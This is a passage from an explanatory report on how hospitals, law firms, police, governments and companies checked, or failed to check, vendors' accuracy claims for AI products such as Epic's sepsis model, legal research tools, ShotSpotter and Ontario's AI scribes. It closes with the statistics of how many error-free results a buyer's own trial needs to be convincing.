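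A hospital that bought the second version because of its AUROC would still have had many false alarms. At the 60% setting, the model would have newly flagged about 51 patients a day across Michigan's hospitals, about seven of whom had sepsis. That share was barely higher than the 12% in the 2021 study, though the model caught 60% of the cases it scored, up from 33%. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

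The last column of the table shows another limit. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases therefore catches only 42% of all cases, although doctors may have recognized sepsis in some of the excluded patients on arrival without the model.

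The scores in the third column matter to a hospital that wants to copy another's settings. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases. All four systems also tuned the model to their own patients before using it, so the study gives no failure rate for a hospital that skips this step. Epic recommends at least 35,000 visits for tuning, which a small rural hospital might need years to collect.

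Even at a single hospital, the result depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another test of the second version, found an AUROC of 0.86 when it counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when it counted every prediction separately. Staff would get about 24 false alerts for each true one by the second method. A hospital's board is more likely to hear the higher figure, even though the lower one is closer to what its nurses experience.

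### Epic's other models

The sepsis model became famous because it did badly, so it may give the wrong impression of vendors' claims in general. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) offer a fairer sample in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They gathered 22 outside tests of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients, and compared the results with Epic's own figures for the six models that had both.

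| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in outside tests | Range across the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | One test |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

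Of the six models, two performed almost exactly as Epic had stated, the readmission model fell slightly short, and the other three fell short by more than 0.10. No model's outside average was higher than Epic's figure.

Some of the shortfall comes from researchers' choice of test patients. Two of the three tests of the mortality model covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank by risk because most are seriously ill. In the third, which covered adults 65 and over, the AUROC was 0.82. The readmission model's 0.51, about as good as a coin toss, came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics by infusion at home. Epic had never claimed 0.73 for that group specifically, but a clinic that treats such patients might have assumed the figure applied.

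A correct average can also mislead a buyer. Epic's figure for the deterioration model was accurate overall, but one test on 500 COVID-19 patients found a figure of 0.63. Patel and colleagues warn that hospitals are less likely to publish disappointing results, which would make the averages too high. For a model as notorious as the first sepsis model, the average could instead be too low, since researchers could expect attention for reporting another failure.

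Epic told TechTarget that most of the tests concerned its first-generation models and that it already advises customers to validate models locally. The advice is sound, and it means that Epic does not expect its published figures to hold everywhere. A hospital can learn whether they hold there only by running the test itself.

### Which hospitals run their own tests

In a 2025 study in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Healthcare Innovation reports that nearly four in five of the hospitals using models had models from the company that supplied their records system.

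In the 2024 round of the American Hospital Association's annual survey, which is the source of these figures, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested it for accuracy. That share includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, so it shouldn't be compared directly with the 61% for 2023. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* counts a hospital as testing only if it evaluated most or all of its models, and Nong and colleagues probably used a similar rule for the 61%. By that stricter standard, the share rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024.

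Another 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" in 2024, which leaves about 3% that said they had tested none of their models. The survey is meant for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the sepsis alarm, the hospital's executives are unlikely to know how often it is wrong.

Hospitals with fewer resources test less. In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. The gap had widened since 2023, when the figures were 66% and 44%. The share was 80% among hospitals using Epic's records system and 52% among those using other vendors' systems. Rural and government-owned hospitals also tested less. Small hospitals may be able to rely on a test by a larger one with similar patients, but the performance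 of Epic's models has varied a lot from place to place.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test models that predict inpatients' risks than models for billing or follow-up care. Nong and colleagues suggested that hospitals may wrongly consider administrative uses low-risk. A billing model can also do harm, for instance by billing a patient for care the insurer should have paid for.

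These answers are the best available record of how hospitals check vendors' claims, but they are limited evidence of what hospitals believed. The survey doesn't cover what the test found, whether the hospital ran it before committing to the product, or what error rate the hospital had expected. A hospital that ran one quick check after installation counts the same as one that compared two products for a year.

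The newest survey, reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), covers much more AI but doesn't show whether hospitals tested it. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, and that the share with generative AI built into their records system rose from 32% to 61% in a year. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes, the kind of product Ontario bought on vendors' attestations. Testing this software is more work than testing a sepsis score, because someone has to compare each note with what the doctor and patient said.

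### Legal research without hallucinations

Companies that sell legal research tools made a bolder promise than Epic. General chatbots were notorious for inventing court cases, so the vendors offered retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of real legal documents and a language model writes an answer from the results. *Hallucination-Free?*, first released in 2024, quotes their claims. Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, Thomson Reuters spoke of avoiding them, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

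Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the tools on more than 200 legal questions, which they fixed in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the products look bad. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* report the results.

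| Product | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 33% |
| GPT-4, a general model without a legal database | 43% |

Searching a legal database reduces errors, as the vendors said. But a law firm that expected no errors would have received a faulty answer to one question in six from the better products and one in three from Westlaw's.

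LexisNexis's claim may still be literally true, because it covers citations, and a tool can cite only real cases while misstating what the judges decided. Lawyers would probably find this error harder to catch than an invented case, because the citation leads to a real judgment that they have to read to notice the mistake. A busy partner who sees "hallucination-free" in an advertisement may not consider that the claim applies only to citations.

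Thomson Reuters objected that the test was unlike ordinary use. It said its own testing had found Westlaw's tool about 90% accurate on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that it had told customers the tool could make mistakes. The researchers did include questions designed to cause errors, such as some that rested on a false premise. If lawyers rarely ask such questions, the error rate in practice could be well below 33%. But Thomson Reuters did not publish the questions behind its 90% figure, so a law firm could not check whether they resembled its own. Even a 10% error rate is hard to reconcile with claims of avoiding hallucinations.

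The choice of questions affects the measured hallucination rate. LLRX also reports an earlier Stanford study in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, compared with 43% here. The model had the same name in both studies, but the researchers asked it different questions.

These figures are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the Stanford researchers appear to have tested earlier versions of the products, and language models have improved greatly since 2024. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research tools and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The comparison gives no new error rate for the tools in the table, because it did not include Westlaw or Lexis and its score combines accuracy with other qualities, such as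 the choice of sources. Unlike the Stanford test, though, it measured how well lawyers do the same work, and a firm that rejects a tool for its errors may be rejecting something more reliable than its junior staff.

No survey seems to have asked law firm partners what error rate they expected when they signed up, so it is unknown how firms interpreted the original promises. Some may have taken "hallucination-free" literally, while others may have assumed their lawyers would check every citation anyway, as professional rules require.

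### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and it had passed 500 cases by late 2025. This count can't be converted into a failure rate because nobody knows how many documents people have filed with AI's help. Few of them have to tell the court that they used it.

The count of court cases involving citations invented by AI leaves out any that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. It will also rise if more people use AI or if courts check more carefully, even if the tools are improving. Many of the cases involve people without a lawyer who used a general chatbot, so the total is weak evidence about the reliability of the products that law firms pay for.

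The cases show that some lawyers filed documents without looking up the citations. A lawyer who did this may have believed the tool never invents cases, or may have known the risk and run out of time. Judges usually ask for an explanation, so their decisions record what some lawyers claim to have believed, but a lawyer facing a fine has a reason to plead ignorance.

### Gunshot alerts in New York

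ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and street poles to detect gunfire. Software classifies each sound, a company employee reviews it within about a minute, and the police receive an alert if it seems to be a shot. The company, now called SoundThinking, has advertised 97% accuracy and a false alarm rate below 0.5%. New York City paid it $45.4 million between 2014 and mid-2023.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) found that police confirmed a shooting after only 8% to 20% of gunshot alerts in the months it sampled. In June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 unfounded, such as when the noise came from firecrackers. For the other 771, they found no evidence either way.

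Nearly all of the disagreement is about those 771 alerts. The share of alerts that were right is 13% if all 771 were false alarms and 95% if all were real shots. The company's figure is near the top of that range because its method counts an alert as correct unless a police department reports a mistake. The auditors counted an alert as a success only if officers found evidence such as a weapon, shell casings, a victim or a witness. Someone can fire a gun without leaving any evidence, so the true share must lie between the two figures, but the audit doesn't show exactly where.

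Smart Cities Dive reports that the company accused the auditors of using the wrong metrics. The police department also argued that 13% was too low, because evidence found after officers leave can confirm a shooting. This argument is reasonable, but the department did not track such cases, so it could not say how much the figure would rise.

The city's contract used yet another measure. From 2022 ShotSpotter had to reach 90% on this formula:

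alerts / (alerts + shootings it missed)

ShotSpotter's score counts every alert as a success, including false ones. In February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts for firecrackers and slammed doors, its score would have risen to 90% (270 / 300). The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* says the contract gave the company a significant incentive to over-report.

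The formula also counts only confirmed shootings as misses but includes alerts that were mostly unconfirmed. If 20% of the 105 Manhattan alerts were confirmed, the highest share in the audit's sample, ShotSpotter would have detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30, a detection rate of 41%. That month was its worst in Manhattan in 2022, and the company said that noise and dense building in Harlem had caused problems there. By early 2023 its score was above 90% in all five boroughs.

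The auditors estimated that officers spent 427 hours in June 2023 on alerts that did not lead to a confirmed shooting. The police most valued the system for speeding up their response. According to publicly available data, they responded to its alerts about five minutes faster than to emergency calls. The auditors measured a difference of 1 minute and 38 seconds, about a third of the public figure, though that could still save someone's life.

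New York is unusual because the buyer's view is on record. In 2021 the police wrote a target for missed shootings into the contract, and they checked the company's performance against it rather than simply accepting the advertised figure. They also had the data to calculate the share of alerts that led to confirmed shootings, but did not do so. When the auditors calculated it, the police rejected the measure, and CBS News reported that the police still considered the tool important. The police later tried to renew the contract.

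A police commander who thinks a missed shooting is far worse than a wasted trip could know that officers find nothing after most alerts and still want the system, so calling this overtrust would be too simple. But a department that has not worked out how many trips it wastes can't know whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

### What the other buyers believed

For the other systems, the evidence about belief is much thinner than the evidence about claims and failures.

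| System | What the vendor said | What buyers believed or checked | What outsiders measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | AUROC of 0.76–0.83 | Expectations unknown; Michigan tested it while already using it | 0.63 at Michigan |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | AUROC of 0.83–0.86 | Expectations unknown; four systems tuned it to their own patients | 0.82–0.92 |
| Epic deterioration model | AUROC of 0.80 | Expectations unknown | 0.79 on average |
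| Legal research tools | Hallucinations avoided or eliminated; citations free of them | Expectations unknown | Hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers |
| ShotSpotter | 97% accuracy | Police checked for missed shootings but not the share of alerts confirmed | 8% to 20% of alerts confirmed |

Some hospitals may never have formed a view of the sepsis model's accuracy. *Bending the patient safety curve* attributes the model's wide use to convenience, because Epic had included it in a records system hospitals already owned. Hospitals may have adopted it without the usual review, as can happen with AI features that public agencies acquire through subscriptions.

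Others were skeptical, including Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the 2021 study. He chaired the Michigan committee that oversaw such tools and had noticed how little vendors disclosed about them. Michigan's hospitals were using the model anyway, so anyone who counted them among its satisfied customers in 2019 would have been wrong about what people there thought.

Many organizations also kept using the first version after the Michigan result became public. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals between them, had the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 still used the first. By then the result had been public for four years and an improved version had been available for nearly three. If those organizations had adopted the model because they thought others had evidence for it, a well-publicized failure should have led many of them to reconsider.

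Some of these hospitals may have tested the first version on their own patients and found that it worked, as it did at one of the four health systems in the 2026 study. Others may have lacked the staff or the 35,000 patient visits needed to set up its replacement. At some, perhaps nobody had read the research.

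## Audits and case histories of single purchases

Buyers seldom record how much a failure rate matters to them compared with price, security or the vendor's location. Ontario's government did when it bought AI scribes, software that drafts doctors' notes. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, scored the bidders and approved 20 vendors. Doctors have been able to buy from the approved list since April 2025, though they may use other products. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), by the Auditor General of Ontario, lists the points available, the average scores and the mistakes evaluators found in the notes.

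The province already had a favorable trial. OntarioMD, which helps the province's doctors use digital tools, had commissioned the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation's *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* to "identify, refine, and validate the value proposition" of scribes, among other tools. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2024) reports that the team quickly tested six scribes, then gave three to 152 family doctors and nurse practitioners for three months. The clinicians spent three fewer hours a week on after-hours paperwork. In an OntarioMD announcement, the head of the Ontario Medical Association called for every doctor in the province to have a scribe, at a time when 2.5 million people there had no family doctor.

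Ontario's leaders therefore had decent evidence that scribes save time, but less evidence about their accuracy. Ha and colleagues, at the hospital institute that ran the trial, wrote that there was limited information on how usable, effective and accurate scribes were.

### How Supply Ontario scored the bidders

In the first stage, vendors attested that they met requirements such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. In the second, they could earn up to 530 points and needed 371 for approval.

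| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format of the notes | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
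| Total | 530 | | 405 |

Supply Ontario set no minimum for any single criterion. A bidder could score zero on accuracy, security and the ten points for controlling bias and still get 407 points out of 530, above the pass mark of 371. The average approved vendor would still have passed by 22 points without the 12 it earned for accuracy. But a vendor with no presence in Ontario lost 159 points, so it needed full marks on everything else to pass.

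A province may have good reasons to favor local companies, such as jobs or easier support. It could have favored them and still rejected any product that scored badly on accuracy.

The auditors recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias. Supply Ontario replied that the combined weight of the mandatory and scored criteria was appropriate. That is a reasonable argument, because a mandatory requirement can matter more than any number of scored points if failing it ends the bid. Some of the points for clinical format also depended on whether a vendor monitors and improves its accuracy. But vendors passed the mandatory stage by attesting that they met the requirements, so that stage did little to check whether the notes were accurate.

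Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future, which may help more than changing the weights. If it had required 15 out of 20 for accuracy, a vendor with the average score of 12 would have failed, no matter how many points it earned for being local.

### What the evaluators saw

To score accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The vendors ran the recordings through their software and returned the notes, which medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health assessed. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors.

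Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included "no masses found" although nobody discussed masses in the recording. Another doctor could read that as an examination result and decide not to examine the patient. Seventeen systems left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of them did so in both, so 23 of the 40 notes were incomplete.

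Supply Ontario approved the products even though its evaluators had evidence of these errors when they scored the bids. The evaluators did mark vendors down, to an average of 12 out of 20, but the lost points made little difference to the total. An official who saw only the totals would have seen a typical vendor pass comfortably with 405, and would have had no reason to ask about wrong drugs.

The test doesn't provide a failure rate for ordinary appointments, because it used only two recordings and they may have been harder than a typical visit. The auditors also didn't report how many mistakes doctors would have made in writing up the same recordings, so the results don't show whether the scribes' notes are worse than the ones they replace.

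Vendors also produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight, because Supply Ontario did not require a live demonstration. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

### What doctors learned from the approval

Supply Ontario had much less evidence about security. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certificate or certificate from HITRUST, a health-data security scheme. Five submitted no assessment of privacy and security risks. The rules allowed vendors to give a future date for supplying such documents, and every vendor declared it had the necessary paperwork.

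A doctor looking at the approved list would get a different impression. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the web page for potential users, says vendors had to provide at least one recognized security certification. Its overview of the criteria also describes a requirement for detailed, high-quality notes but doesn't mention the errors in the test. The page now lists 29 vendors.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who research health technology, recall in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that doctors were assured approved scribes met provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. They think the audit's most significant finding is Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors reported about themselves, rather than the hallucinations. That is a fair criticism of how Supply Ontario handled security. But it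 had independent evidence about accuracy and gave that evidence 4% of the points, so more verification alone would not have changed which vendors passed.

Giancola and Vescera's *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news* describes an approved vendor whose website carried praise from two doctors who do not appear to be registered anywhere in Canada. The reporters found the same headshots elsewhere online under other names, and the vendor did not answer their questions. A few phone calls might have uncovered the problem earlier. Fake testimonials would be a good reason to distrust the vendor's other statements, though they would not prove that the software makes more mistakes than its rivals.

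### The case for the scribes

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, defended the program. According to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026), he stressed that the errors occurred in testing, that doctors make the final decisions, and that scribes save them about five hours of clerical work a week. CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* puts the saving at five to seven hours. Either saving would be a large benefit, but it doesn't measure how often the scribes make errors.

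The point about testing would be stronger if Supply Ontario had made vendors fix the errors and pass a second test before approving them. Tests are meant to predict what will happen in use. Auditor General Shelley Spence also said that doctors were already using AI scribes, including her own doctor at a recent appointment.

The emergency physician Henry Li makes a better objection in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026). He says that the tests took place in 2024 and that models have become much more accurate since. That is very likely true of the underlying models, but the products on the list still need a new test.

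Li's main objection is that doctors must check the notes, as they always have with dictation. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser about correcting one note that gave a patient's home country as Iraq instead of Iran, and another that listed a patient who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker. Haque considers the scribe highly accurate overall.

Checking a note minutes after the conversation is easier than spotting a cancer that software has missed, so doctors may catch errors more often than the radiologists did in the experiments on automation bias. Omissions are harder to catch, because the doctor has to remember what is not on the screen. OntarioMD issued guidance on reviewing notes, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed them. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into whether future purchases can require that confirmation.

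The health minister's office told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 Ontario physicians used scribes and that it knew of no reports of patient harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because if a wrong drug name stays in a record and leads to a bad prescription a year later, people may well blame the doctor who wrote it rather than the scribe.

A national program took more care over its purchase. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes how Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health nationally, offered up to 10,000 clinicians a free one-year license for an AI scribe. Infoway's outside advisers took part in tests and live demonstrations. Clinicians have since used the scribes in more than 11.5 million appointments, and about 90% rated them valuable. That rating measures satisfaction, which can be high even if errors remain. If one note in 1,000 kept a serious error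 after the clinician's review, there would be more than 11,500 such notes.

The auditors cited Britain as a better example because the National Health Service told its organizations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices. The instruction may have had little effect. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 27 scribes were in use in August 2026 and that regulators were treating none of them as a medical device. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found that scribes there also made mistakes in drug names and diagnoses.

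### MD Anderson and IBM Watson

Leaders at the University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center paid for IBM's Watson system for four years without putting it into clinical use. The center signed a contract with IBM in June 2012, the year after Watson became famous for winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson was meant to analyze patients' records and the medical literature and advise oncologists. The center's leaders believed this would let doctors in ordinary community practices treat patients as well as its own specialists did. Fierce Biotech quotes the center's October 2013 announcement, which linked Watson to a "mission to eradicate cancer".

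The belief rested partly on IBM's claims, and IBM stood to gain from it. *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a highly critical blog post by Dinsmore, quotes a contract term under which IBM would receive about a third of the value the center got from a fully operational system, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. But the center's own project leaders were at least as enthusiastic and kept enlarging the project. According to the trade publication CIO, it began with one group of blood cancers, then added five more types of leukemia after eight months and lung cancer two years later.

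A university audit published in early 2017 found that MD Anderson had extended IBM's contract 12 times and spent $62 million on outside firms. CIO reports that IBM received almost $40 million and the consulting firm PwC over $21 million. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives $23 million for PwC, which wrote a business plan. By September 2016, no doctor was using Watson to treat patients, no other hospital had tried it, and it could not read the center's new records system. IBM ended its support that month, and the center put the project on hold.

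The center's board had few early occasions to ask whether the system worked, because almost all the spending went ahead without its approval. DOTmed reports that fees were consistently just below the amount that would have required board approval. Each extension therefore needed the agreement of people who already believed in the project.

The auditors examined contracts and purchasing, and warned readers not to treat their report as an opinion on what Watson could do. Many people still remember the case as Watson failing at treating cancer. According to MM+M, IBM told *Forbes* that the system's recommendations agreed with experts' 90% of the time and that it could have been deployed.

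Results for Watson for Oncology, a separate IBM product, show how much such a figure can depend on the experts and the patients. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviews 26 studies of it in five countries, in which its advice agreed with doctors' decisions in 23% to 96% of cases. Agreement tended to be lower for advanced cancers, for older patients and where the recommended treatments were hard to get. Low agreement may therefore mean that Watson recommended a drug the hospital could not offer. Agreement may also be high because Watson and the doctors made the same mistakes.

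### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna

Two companies that used AI for customer service changed their minds much faster. Both relied more on their own figures than on a vendor's, an approach that might seem safer.

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-center jobs after introducing an AI voice bot that it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized and let the staff keep their jobs, saying it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations".

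Even if the bank's figure was right, it seems too small to justify the cuts. The 2,000 calls a week come to about nine per working day for each of the 45 people. If one person can handle 40 calls a day, the bot had replaced the work of ten people, unless it also shortened the remaining calls. A fall in calls is also a poor measure of whether the bot gave correct answers, because calls also fall when customers give up and go to a branch. The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many staff it needed, but the bot's error rate remains unknown. The bank did not lose faith in AI generally, and announced a partnership with OpenAI the same month.

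In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, satisfied customers as well as human agents did, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person.

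Klarna's two statements may both be true, because the assistant and the staff probably handled different questions. Suppose human agents get equal numbers of simple and difficult questions, and satisfy 90% of customers with simple ones and 70% of those with difficult ones, for an average of 80%. If the assistant gets only simple questions and satisfies 80% of those customers, the company can report equal satisfaction for both, even though the assistant does worse than the agents on simple questions. If the company then cuts too many agents, customers with difficult questions can get worse service.

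Klarna's AI assistant went on handling most of its chats, and by late 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. Siemiatkowski seems to have decided only that some customers need a person, though news reports often say Klarna gave up on AI. Klarna was also preparing for its September 2025 public share offering, so it had reasons to appear efficient in 2024 and attentive to customers in 2025.

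### Why some purchases become case histories

These four purchases are publicly known because someone had the power or a reason to expose them. Ontario and the University of Texas have auditors, the bank's staff had a union, and Klarna's chief executive chose to speak to a reporter. A private insurer that drops a fraud tool has no reason to announce it. Companies in Dataiku's survey had abandoned agent systems, but very few of those cases have become publicly known.

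Successes attract even less attention. Suppose 1,000 companies buy an AI system, and it fails at 100 of them. If the press reports 20 of the failures and nine of the successes, 69% of the 29 cases in the news will be failures, compared with 10% of all cases. Vendors' customer stories have the opposite bias, so an executive's impression may depend mostly on whether they read more news or more marketing.

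Official collections of cases can have this problem too. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers AI incidents and hazards. The AI-written summary in its entry on Ontario, OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026), says the errors were already occurring in testing "and some actual use", although the audit's error counts all come from the test. Because the monitor gathers incidents and hazards, an appointment in which a scribe gets everything right does not produce an entry.

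Details can also change as people retell a case. In the C.D. Howe Institute's account of the Ontario audit, the tests came after the vendor evaluation, but the auditors describe them as part of the bidding. If the tests had come later, Supply Ontario would have approved the scribes without knowing about the errors.

Hindsight makes the early warnings in a case look more obvious than they were. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a little-known 19th-century war and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those he told how the war ended rated that outcome as more likely than those he did not tell. Similarly, anyone who knows that MD Anderson never used Watson on patients may see 12 contract extensions as missed warnings, though the same extensions might have looked like persistence if the project had succeeded.

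The people involved also revise their explanations. Dinsmore points out that Lynda Chin, who led the Watson project, told the news site STAT that it struggled because of messy records, too little data, and the challenge of fitting the system into clinical practice. She instead told the auditors about a lack of interest from partner hospitals and slow security reviews. All five factors may have contributed, but executives who read only one account would draw different lessons depending on which one they read.

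Documents from the time of a purchase are better evidence than later explanations. Ontario's scoring rules and the evaluators' comments date from before the public criticism, so they show fairly directly how much the buyer cared about accuracy. MD Anderson's records are much poorer. The university's chancellor, William McRaven, said that targets had shifted during the project and that nobody could determine whether the contractors had met the revised ones because the documents were incomplete.

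## What a buyer's own trial can show

Supply Ontario judged its AI scribes on two recordings. A buyer that wants better evidence can run a trial on its own work and count the mistakes. How much the count can show depends on how many cases the buyer checks, how it picks them, and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

### How many clean results are enough

Suppose the insurer's fraud tool gets 100 claims right in a row. A perfect tool would always do that, but a tool that fails on 2% of claims would also do it in about one of every eight such trials. If the failure rate is *p* and the claims are independent of each other, the chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small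 *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest failure rate that can't be ruled out is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

| Results checked, all correct | Failure rate could still be as high as | Checking time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule to 1975 in the medical literature and notes that it also applies to subgroups. If only 20 of the insurer's 100 claims were handwritten, the tool could still fail on up to 14% of handwritten ones.

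Fraudulent claims are the subgroup that matters most to the insurer. A trial on 500 claims would include about ten frauds, and a tool that caught all ten could still miss up to 26% of frauds in the long run. To show a miss rate below 5%, the tool would have to catch 59 frauds without a miss. Finding that many would take roughly 3,000 ordinary claims, and someone would have to investigate every claim to know which were fraudulent. Old cases of proven fraud take less work to test on, but staff already caught them, so they are probably easier to detect.

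A strict test can also reject a good product. If the insurer demands fewer than one failure in 1,000 claims and the tool fails once in 2,000, the tool has a 22% chance of processing 3,000 claims without a failure. The insurer could allow one failure and check about 4,700 claims instead, but it should choose the rule before it sees any results. A tool that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 100 claims. If the vendor gets up to five attempts, the chance of passing one rises to 22%.

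*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for putting an upper limit on the chance that the next use of a system will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Testers can look at the results as often as they like and stop when the evidence is good enough. On records of real coding sessions, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring that limit below 10%. When a cheaper automatic labeler did most of the labeling, only 896 sessions needed a trusted label, but the total rose to 8,943.

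Few buyers will run 3,000 sessions to learn that about one in ten might still produce an unexpected result. The method also counts a misspelled name and a deleted database as equal failures. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents do little harm and a few are catastrophic. No affordable trial can rule out a catastrophe that happens once in 100,000 uses. An insurer worried about a mistaken $1 million payment would do better to cap the payments the system can make.

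### Long tasks

AI agents carry out many steps in a row, so small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). To complete 99% of such tasks without a mistake, it could make only one mistake in about 5,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Agents sometimes repair mistakes, and researchers disagree about how the risk changes over a task. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested in 2025 that the risk is constant for each minute of work a human would need. A year later he concluded that it falls as a task goes on.

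*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at each step and the other half carry 10%, the average risk at the first step is 5.5%. After ten steps, about two-thirds of the riskier tasks have failed, so the average risk among the tasks still running is 3.5%, although no task has become safer. Using repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found some evidence against a falling risk for five leading models. That result depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues.

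A buyer doesn't need to settle this argument. If the agent will process whole claims, the trial should use whole claims, because an estimate based on five-minute demonstrations depends on which theory is right.

### The same task, many times

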